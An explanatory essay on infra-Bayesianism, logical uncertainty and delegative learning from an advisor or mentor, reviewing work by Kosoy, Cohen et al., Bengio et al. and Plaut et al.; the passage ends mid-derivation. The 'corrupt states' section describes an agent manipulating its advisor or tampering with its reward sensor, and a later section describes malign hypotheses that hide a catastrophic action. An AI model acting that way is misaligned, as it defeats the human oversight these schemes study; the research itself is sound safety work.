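# Infra-Bayesianism, logical uncertainty and learning from an advisor

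## Bayesian agents, logical uncertainty and the advisor problem

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents whose world is too complex for any of their own hypotheses to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, began publishing it in 2020 as a sequence of posts. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing them up and filling out the proof sketches. According to Brittany Gelb's overview, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory grew out of Kosoy's research programme, the Learning-Theoretic Agenda.

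Infra-Bayesianism modifies Bayesian decision theory, roughly by replacing single probability distributions with sets of them, so the Bayesian account has to come first. An agent that takes advice is a convenient running example, because anyone who asks an expert a question they could not answer themselves is already in the situation that causes problems for the Bayesian account.

### A game with an advisor

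Suppose an agent plays a game in rounds. Each round it receives a yes/no question, for example whether a certain thousand-digit number has a prime factor ending in 3. The agent knows the number and the rules of arithmetic, which determine the answer, but it doesn't have enough computing time to work it out. An advisor, either a person or a machine, gives an answer, and the agent follows the advice or declines. The reward is 1.1 for following correct advice, −1 for following wrong advice and 0 for declining. The agent can tell from its reward whether the advice was right only if it followed the advice.

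The payoffs come from a bet in Gelb (2025), *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, where a powerful predictor named Omega chooses which question to ask. The advisor is an addition to that bet.

Write $p$ for the probability that the advice is right. Following then pays, on average,

$$1.1\,p - 1\,(1-p) = 2.1\,p - 1,$$

which is above zero only if $p > 1/2.1 \approx 0.476$. The threshold lies a little below one half because a win is slightly larger than a loss. An advisor who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.89 a round, and following one who is right 40% of the time loses 0.16 a round. (With a 40% advisor the clever move would be to bet on the opposite answer, but the rules don't allow it.) An average of this kind, with each outcome's value weighted by its probability, is an expected utility, and a Bayesian agent acts so as to make its expected utility as large as possible.

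### Hypotheses, updating and policies

The agent doesn't know $p$, so it needs hypotheses, which are candidate descriptions of the environment. The environment is everything the agent deals with, which here means the questions, the advisor and the payoffs. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) defines an environment as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's next action, and returns a probability for each possible observation.

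Suppose the agent has just two hypotheses. In each round, independently of the others, the advice is right with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.4 under the second. The agent's prior, which is the weight it gives each hypothesis before it has seen anything, is one half for each. The first piece of advice is then right with probability 0.65, and following it has an expected payoff of 0.365, so the agent follows it.

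Suppose the advice turns out wrong. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The 0.9 hypothesis assigned probability 0.1 to a wrong answer, so its weight becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weight of the 0.4 hypothesis becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. After rescaling, the weights are 1/7 and 6/7, and the probability that the next advice is right falls to about 0.471, just under the threshold. Following the advice would now lose 0.01 on average.

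If only one round remains, the agent should decline. If two remain, it should follow, because a correct answer would raise the probability to about 0.536 and give following in the last round an expected utility of 0.126. Following once, then following again only if the answer was correct, has an expected utility of about 0.05 over the two rounds, compared with zero for declining twice. The agent therefore does better by choosing a whole policy than by judging each round alone. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. The Bayes-optimal policy has the greatest expected utility under the agent's prior.

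### Regret and traps

Regret is the gap between what the agent obtained and what the best policy would have obtained, and it means little without a specified set of policies to compare against. In the advisor game, a natural benchmark is a player who knows how reliable the advisor is but, like the agent, can't compute the answers. That player always follows an advisor who is right 90% of the time, so an agent that declines ten times has an expected regret of 8.9. If the advisor is right 40% of the time, the player always declines, and an agent that follows ten times has an expected regret of 1.6.

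An agent can't learn about an unknown environment without some regret. Learning theorists ask that this regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses that requirement to make "the agent learns the environment" precise, then shows that no agent can meet it in both of the following two-state environments. In the first, the agent starts in a state where action *a* gives a reward of 1 each time. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves permanently to a second state, where every action gives 0. The other environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, and every policy has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them. The zero-reward state is a trap, meaning a state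 from which lost value can never be recovered.

The advisor game as described has no traps. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and the next round starts afresh, so the agent can safely test the advisor. Testing isn't safe where there are traps, which is why the agent in Kosoy's paper can let an advisor choose its action. This is called delegation. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good model of what to do in an environment that might contain traps.

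### What the agent can expect to learn

Suppose the advisor really is right with probability 0.9 in each round. Then one of the agent's two hypotheses is true and has positive weight in the prior. Gelb calls this a grain of truth. The setting is realizable, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

In a realizable setting, a Bayesian agent's predictions about the future become close to the true ones as observations accumulate, with true probability 1. This follows from a theorem on the "merging of opinions" that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem requires every event to which the agent gives probability zero to have true probability zero as well. Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, calls this condition absolute continuity of the true measure with respect to the agent's. A grain of truth, meaning any positive initial weight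 on the true hypothesis, is enough to meet it. The agent gives an event probability zero only if every hypothesis with positive weight does, and the true hypothesis is one of them.

The theorem covers only predictions about what happens under the policy the agent follows. Gelb notes that the agent may keep false beliefs about what would have happened under other policies. For example, an agent that always declines will soon predict its own payoffs perfectly, since they are all 0, but will never learn whether the advisor was any good.

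The condition is also hard to satisfy. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* considers two agents who watch the same sequence of zeros and ones, each with a prior drawn at random in a very permissive sense. The probability that they come to agree even about the next observation is zero. Almost surely, each prior assigns probability one to a set of sequences to which the other assigns probability zero. So data alone don't bring opinions together, and the agreement in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem comes from an assumption about the prior.

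Suppose that assumption fails in the game because the true reliability is 0.6, which neither hypothesis allows. After the agent has followed advice for many rounds, the record fits 0.4 better than 0.9, because a 40% rate of wrong answers is very unlikely if the reliability is 0.9. The agent becomes nearly certain of 0.4, and more data would make it more certain. It therefore declines advice that is worth 0.26 a round. Adding a hypothesis for 0.6 would repair this particular prior, but the interesting question is whether such a repair is always available.

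### Uncertainty about what follows

The discussion so far has treated the advisor's correctness as random, but whether a given number has a prime factor ending in 3 follows from information the agent already has.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using a computer whose program the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they haven't seen, in which case they have to look at the coin. Or they may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and they haven't worked it out. In that case, thinking helps and no new observation is necessary. The second kind is called logical uncertainty. It is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, and it comes from limited computation rather than missing evidence.

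Standard probability theory has no room for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* lists three axioms. Every probability lies between 0 and 1; every tautology has probability 1; and if two propositions are incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Now let $A$ imply $B$. Then $A$ and not-$B$ are incompatible, so

$$P(A) + P(\text{not-}B) = P(A \text{ or not-}B) \le 1.$$

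Since "$B$ or not-$B$" is a tautology, $P(\text{not-}B) = 1 - P(B)$. Together, the two facts give $P(A) \le P(B)$, so a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it. Let $A$ be the axioms of arithmetic that a proof uses, of which the agent is certain, and let $B$ be the theorem. Then $P(B) = 1$, however long the proof and whether or not anyone has found it. (The argument counts every truth of logic as a tautology.) Garrabrant and colleagues note that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of this problem, known to philosophers as logical omniscience, back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

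In the advisor game, a logically omniscient agent would know the answer to every question before the advisor spoke, so it would need the advisor only as a way to place bets. It would follow the advice when it was right and decline when it was wrong. With an advisor who is right 90% of the time, it would earn an average of 0.99 a round and never lose.

The agent with two hypotheses could give the first piece of advice a probability of 0.65 only because its hypotheses leave out the content of the questions. They describe only whether each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the agent can be uncertain about that in the ordinary way. Once its beliefs also cover the number it is asked about, the laws of arithmetic and what the advisor said, the axioms of probability allow only 0 or 1. Ignoring the content works, but it prevents the agent from learning that the advisor is good at some kinds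 of question and bad at others.

A defender of the axioms can answer that they describe an ideal, and that real agents should merely come as close as they can. That is fair as far as it goes, but it gives little guidance to an agent with a fixed budget of computing time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that no computable distribution can assign probabilities in a way that is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so for arithmetic as a whole the ideal is out of reach of any program. Another response is to weaken the axioms, and require $P(A) \le P(B)$ only once the agent has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which probabilities to assign before the proof arrives, and that is the only time the agent needs them. (Their own proposal, logical induction, is an attempt to say.)

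The agent also cannot protect itself by giving every coherent hypothesis a nonzero probability, though this would seem to secure a grain of truth. Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that only ideally rational, logically omniscient agents could comply with this principle.

### Why an advisor raises the problem twice

The agent is logically uncertain about both the answer to the question and what the advisor will say. Suppose the advisor is a program and the agent has its complete source code. The program's output on today's question then follows from facts the agent already has, as the prime factors do, but the agent cannot compute either. If it could run the advisor's reasoning itself, it would have no reason to ask.

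In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy argues that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses at once, so each must require less computation than the agent itself, and the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". An advisor with more computing power than the agent doesn't fit in the agent's prior either. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the world, which contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no tractable class of hypotheses will contain a complete description of it. The setting is then not realizable, and guarantees that require a grain of truth, such as the merging of opinions, no longer apply. The problem is worse if the advisor can predict the agent. Gelb observes that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob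 can't have a perfect model of Omega, because he would then have a perfect model of himself.

A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubts that an agent needs to reproduce the advisor, and gives an example. A learner faces an unknown function that assigns a number to each network. It knows that the number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute on large networks. But the learner can choose its queries, so it submits a network of *n* points in which every pair is connected. The first function returns *n* and the second returns 1, so one easy query identifies the function.

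A reply in the same discussion accepts the example but calls the point mostly immaterial, because outside contrived cases a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn will rarely contain any that are infeasible to evaluate. That seems right about describing the whole universe, but a bit hasty about advisors. In the game, the agent needs to know how likely the advice is to be right, which it might learn from something like the reader's test. It doesn't need to predict what the advisor will say.

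*Embedded Agency* points out that Bayesian updating requires a clear account of what probability each hypothesis assigns to each observation. The agent can work out these probabilities for easy questions but not for hard ones, so its evidence about the advisor comes from the easy ones. The test therefore can't rule out an advisor that is right about fully connected networks and guesses about all the others.

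## How a Bayesian agent learns from an advisor

In each of Kosoy's two environments, one of the actions *a* and *b* gives a reward of 1 per round and the other leads to zero reward forever. Which action is the good one differs between the environments. Suppose a third action, waiting, gives 0.6 per round and reveals nothing about the environment. An agent that assigns each environment probability one half expects about 0.5 per round from trying *a* or *b*, so it waits. Because it learns nothing by waiting, it waits forever, even though one of the other actions would give 1 per round. If waiting gave 0.4, the agent would try *a* or *b*, with an even chance of getting zero reward forever.

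Kosoy's 2017 post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the cautious failure "Bayesian paranoia". More computation would not fix it, because the agent has already chosen the best policy under its prior.

Most guarantees in learning theory rely on assumptions that avoid the problem of traps. As Kosoy describes in the 2019 paper, some results require an environment without traps, and others let the environment reset after each episode. Another approach compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present state, so its regret does not include what it lost by falling into a trap. Algorithms built for such guarantees explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery.

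The agent therefore needs knowledge that it can't safely gather. People often have such knowledge but can't write it down as a formal specification, and an advisor can pass it on by acting.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's paper uses finite Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states and actions, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows the reward for each state but not the transition probabilities. It has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each of which specifies both the transition probabilities and the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. The hypotheses all start with equal weight.

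The advisor can be quite mediocre as long as it is "$\epsilon$-sane". This means that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

The agent then proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and adopts an optimal policy for that hypothesis.
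2. In each round, it looks up the action that this policy recommends. If there is any remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action in the current state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
3. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It updates its weights on both by Bayes' rule.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If it discards the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the test in step 2, and delegates when there are none.

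The test in step 2 works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action it might take is safe. An action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe under all of them. Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, a single far-fetched hypothesis could make it keep delegating.

If *a* and *b* are the only actions, the agent needs to delegate only once. Whichever action it draws, the advisor would never take that action under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The advisor then takes the safe action, which rules out the wrong hypothesis because that hypothesis gave the action probability zero.

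In the discussion under the 2017 post, Kosoy gives an example in which the agent learns which actions are safe by watching the advisor, and which of those is best from the rewards. There are three actions. One leads to a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. Suppose the advisor takes the useless action 90% of the time and the good one 10% of the time. The agent delegates at first, because each action is a trap under some hypothesis. The advisor probably takes the useless action, and the agent sees a reward of 0. Either of the other two actions may still be the trap, so the agent keeps delegating until the advisor takes the good one, which takes ten delegations on average. From then on the agent gets a reward of 1 each round, whereas the advisor alone would average 0.1.

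### The regret bound and its assumptions

Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward $n$ rounds ahead counts for $\gamma^n$ of its value. The effective planning horizon is then $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. Kosoy rescales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and averages it over which of the $N$ hypotheses is true. Up to a constant factor, the result is at most

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar{t}}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{H}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{T}{H}\cdot\frac{K \ln N}{\eta^2},$$

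where $K$ stands for $|\mathcal{A}| + 1/\epsilon$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly a non-fatal error can be. The term $\eta N$ covers the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. The term $\bar{t}/T$ is the price of changing plans between intervals, which is why very short intervals are bad. The square root bounds the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses, and the last term bounds the loss from rounds in which delegation interrupts the plan.

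If $\eta$ shrinks as $H^{-1/4}$ and $T$ grows as $H^{1/4}$, all four terms shrink as $H^{-1/4}$. In unscaled units, total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives 10 delegations and a regret of 1,000.

The agent delegates rarely because it learns from each delegation. It delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so seeing what the advisor does reduces its uncertainty, on average, by at least order $\eta\epsilon$. Its uncertainty starts at $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most about $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

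However, the worst-case version of the bound contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, so with a thousand hypotheses and every other factor set to 1, it is vacuous unless the horizon exceeds $10^{18}$ rounds. The agent also has to know the discount factor in advance, since $\eta$ and $T$ depend on it.

The bound assumes realizability, meaning that one of the $N$ hypotheses is right about both the environment and the advisor. The delegation test requires only a list of the actions the advisor would never take, but the Bayesian update requires the advisor's probabilities. An agent that can't run the advisor's reasoning may have neither the list nor the probabilities. If the advisor does something that every remaining hypothesis rules out, the update divides by zero, and the paper then allows the agent to do anything (it suggests starting again from equal weights). A more dangerous error causes no division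 by zero. If every hypothesis wrongly allows that the advisor might take some action *c*, which the advisor in fact avoids because *c* is a trap, the agent will take *c* without asking.

### When only the advisor knows the reward

The earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats a harder case in which the agent can't observe the reward and has to infer what is valuable from the advisor's choices. A merely sane advisor is no longer good enough, because an agent watching the advisor who takes the useless action 90% of the time would naturally conclude that the useless action was the valuable one.

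The post therefore requires the advisor's choices to closely follow the value of the actions. A soft maximiser, whose probability of taking an action falls exponentially as the expected loss from it grows, meets this requirement if its precision grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, where $t$ is the planning horizon. In the three-action example, the probability of taking the trap action must then fall faster than $e^{-t^{2/3}}$. The advisor need only favour the good action over the useless one by a factor slightly above $1 + t^{-1/3}$. With a horizon of a million rounds, these expressions equal $e^{-10{,}000}$ and 1.01, so the advisor can take the useless action almost as often as the good one but must almost never take the trap action. The agent delegates for something like $t^{2/3}$ rounds, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on. It earns close to 1 a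 round, while the advisor alone earns a little over one half.

A reader of the post asked whether a soft maximiser must sometimes enter the trap. Kosoy replied that it can, but that the probability goes to zero as the horizon grows. The probability falls because the assumption requires the advisor to be more careful as more is at stake, so a person with a fixed error rate, however low, doesn't satisfy it.

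In exchange, the result covers environments that are not Markov decision processes, and priors over countably infinite sets of hypotheses, one of which must still be true. The post also treats an advisor who doesn't know the environment and only has beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent approaches the policy that is Bayes-optimal under the advisor's beliefs. Kosoy regards this as a way for designers to give the agent their knowledge without building an elaborate prior by hand.

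*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also from 2017, makes the reward visible again, which lets it weaken the assumption to the sanity condition of the 2019 paper.

### Corrupt states

An agent can also do damage by making its sources of information unreliable. It might manipulate its advisor, sabotage the advice channel, or alter its reward sensor so that every reading is high. Kosoy calls the resulting states corrupt. In the version with a merely sane advisor, neither the advice nor the reward signal is reliable in a corrupt state.

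Once the agent is in a corrupt state, it can't learn that it should have stayed out, because everything it observes there may be false. Kosoy therefore treats corruption like a trap. The advisor must be sane in every uncorrupted state and must never move from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one. The delegation test then keeps the agent out of corrupt states, because the agent takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. The inverse variant also requires the advisor to behave as though the agent would follow the worst possible policy after any corruption. Kosoy concedes that this assumption is generally much too strong.

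The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2019), where Kosoy was a research associate, summarised the result as showing that, under certain assumptions, nobody will tamper with the agent's reward or advice channel, and the advisor can't cause corruption either. But the advisor's immunity is one of those assumptions. The merely-sane post acknowledges that this condition is unrealistic for humans, because it requires an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. MIRI also mentions a later variant that relaxes the condition, in which the agent can avert catastrophes that the advisor could not avert alone.

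### Asking when plausible hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops the reward. Its agent, the imitator, only tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and it can hand any decision to the demonstrator. The environment never resets and doesn't have to be a Markov decision process. The imitator has a countable class of models of the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

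At each step the imitator ranks its models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number chosen in advance. Write $\Pi^\alpha$ for the models it keeps. The imitator takes action $a$ on its own with probability

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a),$$

which is the lowest probability that any of these models gives to the demonstrator's choosing $a$. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

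Suppose three models remain, and they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to sending an email and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to holding it back. The imitator sends it with probability 0.6, holds it back with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues test the rule on a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the pattern of recommendations looks wrong. The imitator considers about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients need a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the imitator queried on about 4% of those steps. The true model was in the class, so the experiment tests how efficiently the imitator queries when realizability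 holds.

The theorems need the same assumption, which the paper states at the outset. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. The probability that the true model always remains in $\Pi^\alpha$ is at least $1 - \alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ should be well below $w$. As long as the true model remains, the imitator can't take an action more often than the demonstrator would, because the true model is one of those over which it takes the minimum. The probability of asking also tends to zero, in the sense that the expected sum of its cubes over all time is at most

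$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

For the travel agency, with equal prior weights, this comes to about $2 \times 10^{50}$, whereas the imitator asked 487 questions. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha^{-3}$ unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

The main theorem shows that an event very unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator, in environments where an action has the same effect whoever chose it. The guarantee requires no limit on how bad the event is, but it is numerically very weak. With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the demonstrator's probability of causing the event must be below roughly $e^{-17{,}000{,}000}$ for the bound to be informative over the first thousand steps. I take the theorem as evidence that the rule has the right general form, but I wouldn't use the bound as a safety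 margin.

### Malign hypotheses

A prior broad enough to contain a good model of a person will also contain some very bad ones. The imitation paper suggests, for example, a prior over all programs that compute a policy in linear time. Some of these programs might predict the person accurately for years and then predict a disastrous action when it would do the most harm. Past data can't rule out such malign hypotheses, because until that moment they predict as well as the true model does.

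Suppose a malign hypothesis has weight 0.7 and the true one 0.3, and someone asks the imitator to transfer the company's savings abroad. The true hypothesis predicts with certainty that the person it imitates would refuse, while the malign one predicts with certainty that they would agree. An agent that drew a hypothesis at random by weight, or took the weighted average of the two, would make the transfer with probability 0.7. The minimum rule gives both actions probability 0, so the imitator is certain to ask the person. The person refuses, and the malign hypothesis drops to zero weight after one question. This protection works as long as the true hypothesis is still in $\Pi^\alpha$, even if the imitator can't recognise the malign one.

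In Kosoy's delegation test, too, one remaining hypothesis is enough to stop an action. A malign hypothesis can still waste the advisor's time by disagreeing about harmless things, although it loses weight each time it is wrong. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that its guarantee holds for any prior that includes the truth, but that the speed of learning depends on the prior. It leaves to future work how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

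Abram Demski objects that no hypothesis will predict all of a person's quirks, so the agent may discard the good one. The minimum rule can even speed this up. Suppose the person always picks the left-hand one of two identical forms. The good hypothesis is right about everything important but misses this habit, and gives left and right probability one half each. A malign hypothesis predicts the habit exactly. Whenever the forms come up, the two hypotheses disagree, so the imitator asks half the time, and every answer halves the weight of the good hypothesis relative to the malign one. If they start with equal weight and $\alpha$ is one in a million, the good hypothesis is discarded after 20 answers. When the request to transfer the savings arrives, the imitator doesn't ask, because no remaining hypothesis disagrees with the malign one.

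The theorem that the true model stays in $\Pi^\alpha$ does not apply here, because neither hypothesis is true. A smaller $\alpha$ only delays the problem. Dividing $\alpha$ by a thousand allows about ten more answers, but multiplies the bound on asking by a billion.

Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator, and that realizability is infeasible in many contexts. They suggest that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will plausibly rarely cause it either. That may be true when the errors are benign. In the example with the forms, however, the hypothesis that best approximates the person's observed behaviour is the malign one, and it causes the bad event with certainty. Adding a hypothesis that combines good judgement about money with the habit about forms would fix the example,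 but it would fix the general problem only if some hypothesis in the class can represent all of a person's habits at once.

Kosoy's remedy for missing hypotheses is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis doesn't have to predict everything. A hypothesis could then specify what the person does about money and leave the choice of form open, so the habit wouldn't have to count against the hypothesis.

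### Guardrails and mentors

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) applies the same kind of caution to vetoing actions. Its guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The cautious version uses the highest estimate from any theory that remains plausible given the data, much as the imitator uses the lowest probability that the demonstrator would take an action.

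They tested it on a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and some choices can kill it. A guardrail that averaged over theories prevented all deaths at strict thresholds but allowed many at looser ones. The cautious guardrail tended to overestimate harm, which protected the agent even at looser thresholds, though the results depended strongly on $\alpha$, the parameter that determines which theories count as plausible. The paper proves that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at least $1 - \alpha/P(v^*)$ of the time, where $P(v^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $P(v^*) = 0.1$, that is 90%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, although in the experiments the actual frequency was well above the bound for larger $\alpha$. This guarantee, too, needs realizability, because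 the formula divides by the prior weight of the true theory.

Benjamin Plaut and co-authors avoid Bayesian inference, mainly because it is hard to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, and the agent never observes it. The goal is to keep the product of these probabilities over all rounds close to the mentor's, while the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks tends to zero.

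They first prove that this is impossible in general. Their construction divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Each mistake adds little risk, but the agent can't infer the correct action in one section from the answer in another. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the agent can ask the mentor 1,000 questions, and the penalty for a mistake grows with slope 1 from the edge of a section to its middle. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and gets half of them wrong. An average mistake lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by only about one part in 40,000, but it makes so many mistakes that its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 1 for the mentor.

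The positive result adds two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Second, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must be nearly as good as copying what the mentor would do now, with a difference in payoff of at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this second assumption local generalization. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the current input is too far from every past input on which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Under these assumptions, both the agent's regret and its rate of asking tend to zero.

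The rate of questions per round can fall very slowly. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the number of questions over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithmic and constant factors. Ignoring those factors, the agent would ask about 100,000 questions in a million rounds for one dimension and about 720,000 for ten.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, in Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. Average regret and how often the agent asks for help both tend to zero. They compare their work with Kosoy's, which assumes finitely many states and a finite set of hypotheses for which the agent can compute the posterior. But Kosoy's agent can learn to act optimally from a mediocre but sane advisor, whereas theirs only comes to match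 its mentor.

Both of these papers assume that the agent's hypotheses about the mentor include the mentor's actual policy, an assumption the 2025 paper calls realizability. The policy doesn't have to be good, and the agent doesn't need a true hypothesis about the environment.

Local generalization is a reasonable assumption for many physical tasks. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries a similar risk of cancer to a 3.1 mm spot. The assumption is much less reasonable for the questions in the advisor game. Knowing whether a thousand-digit number has a prime factor ending in 3 gives almost no information about whether the next number has one. The agent needs a distance measure under which nearby questions have similar answers, though it doesn't need to know the right encoding of its inputs. For factoring, finding such a measure looks about as hard as answering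 the questions.

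## Why Bayesian learning fails when the truth is too complex to compute

The agents that Kosoy and Cohen and colleagues describe are guaranteed to learn from an advisor only if one of their hypotheses is true. Adding the true hypothesis when it is missing would fix this, but for some environments no agent can include it, however carefully its designers choose the prior.

### Hypotheses an agent cannot hold

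Suppose an agent can carry out $C$ steps of computation per round. To update its weights, it has to work out the probability that each hypothesis gave to the latest observation. If this takes $c_i$ steps for hypothesis $i$, then

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N < C,$$

because the agent also needs some steps to choose its action. Each hypothesis therefore takes less computation than the agent does. If a thousand hypotheses share the budget equally, each gets less than a thousandth of it. A faster computer raises the limit, but if the agent uses the extra speed, its own reasoning becomes more expensive to reproduce as well. So a hypothesis that has to reproduce the agent's reasoning never fits, and neither does one that has to reproduce some other system of the same complexity. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity.

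The limit applies to whichever way of computing a prediction takes the least computation. For example, an agent can predict a pocket calculator's output by doing the sum itself, without simulating the circuits.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives another argument, which doesn't depend on counting steps. Suppose a hypothesis correctly predicts the agent's next action, and the agent can work out the prediction before it acts. The agent could then adopt the policy of doing the opposite, and the hypothesis would be wrong.

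Kosoy concludes in an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The prior weights sum to 1 and all of them sit on hypotheses that take little computation, so the agent is certain that one of these hypotheses is true. Updating can't give weight to a hypothesis that starts with none, so no evidence can change this certainty. Putting a prior over priors doesn't help, because the agent can average them into a single distribution, which it must again be able to compute.

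The agent's dogmatic belief is about probabilities, so it still allows for irregular observations. If each bit is an independent toss of a fair coin, for example, the probabilities take almost no computation, even though almost certainly no program could generate the resulting sequence. But the agent rules out irregularity whose probabilities are too hard for it to compute, such as bits that a more powerful agent chooses in response to the weaker agent's predictions.

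### Laplace's rule on three sequences

A wrong prior can be harmless or disastrous depending on the sequence. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with an agent that watches coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely at first. After $h$ heads in $N$ flips, its probability that the next flip is heads is

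$$\frac{h+1}{N+2},$$

which is Laplace's rule of succession.

If the coin has a fixed bias, the rule's estimate approaches it. With a bias of 0.7, for example, the agent will see about 700 heads in 1,000 flips, and 700 heads gives an estimate of 701/1002, or just under 0.7.

If the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads, the rule's probability tends to one half. The rule misses this simple pattern, but no fixed bias can do better than one half here, and the agent doesn't become confident of anything false.

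In the last sequence the runs double in length, with 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of a run of $2^k$ heads, there have been $2^{k+1}-1$ flips, of which $1 + 4 + 16 + \dots + 2^k = (2^{k+2}-1)/3$ were heads. The rule gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{(2^{k+2}-1)/3 + 1}{2^{k+1}+1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

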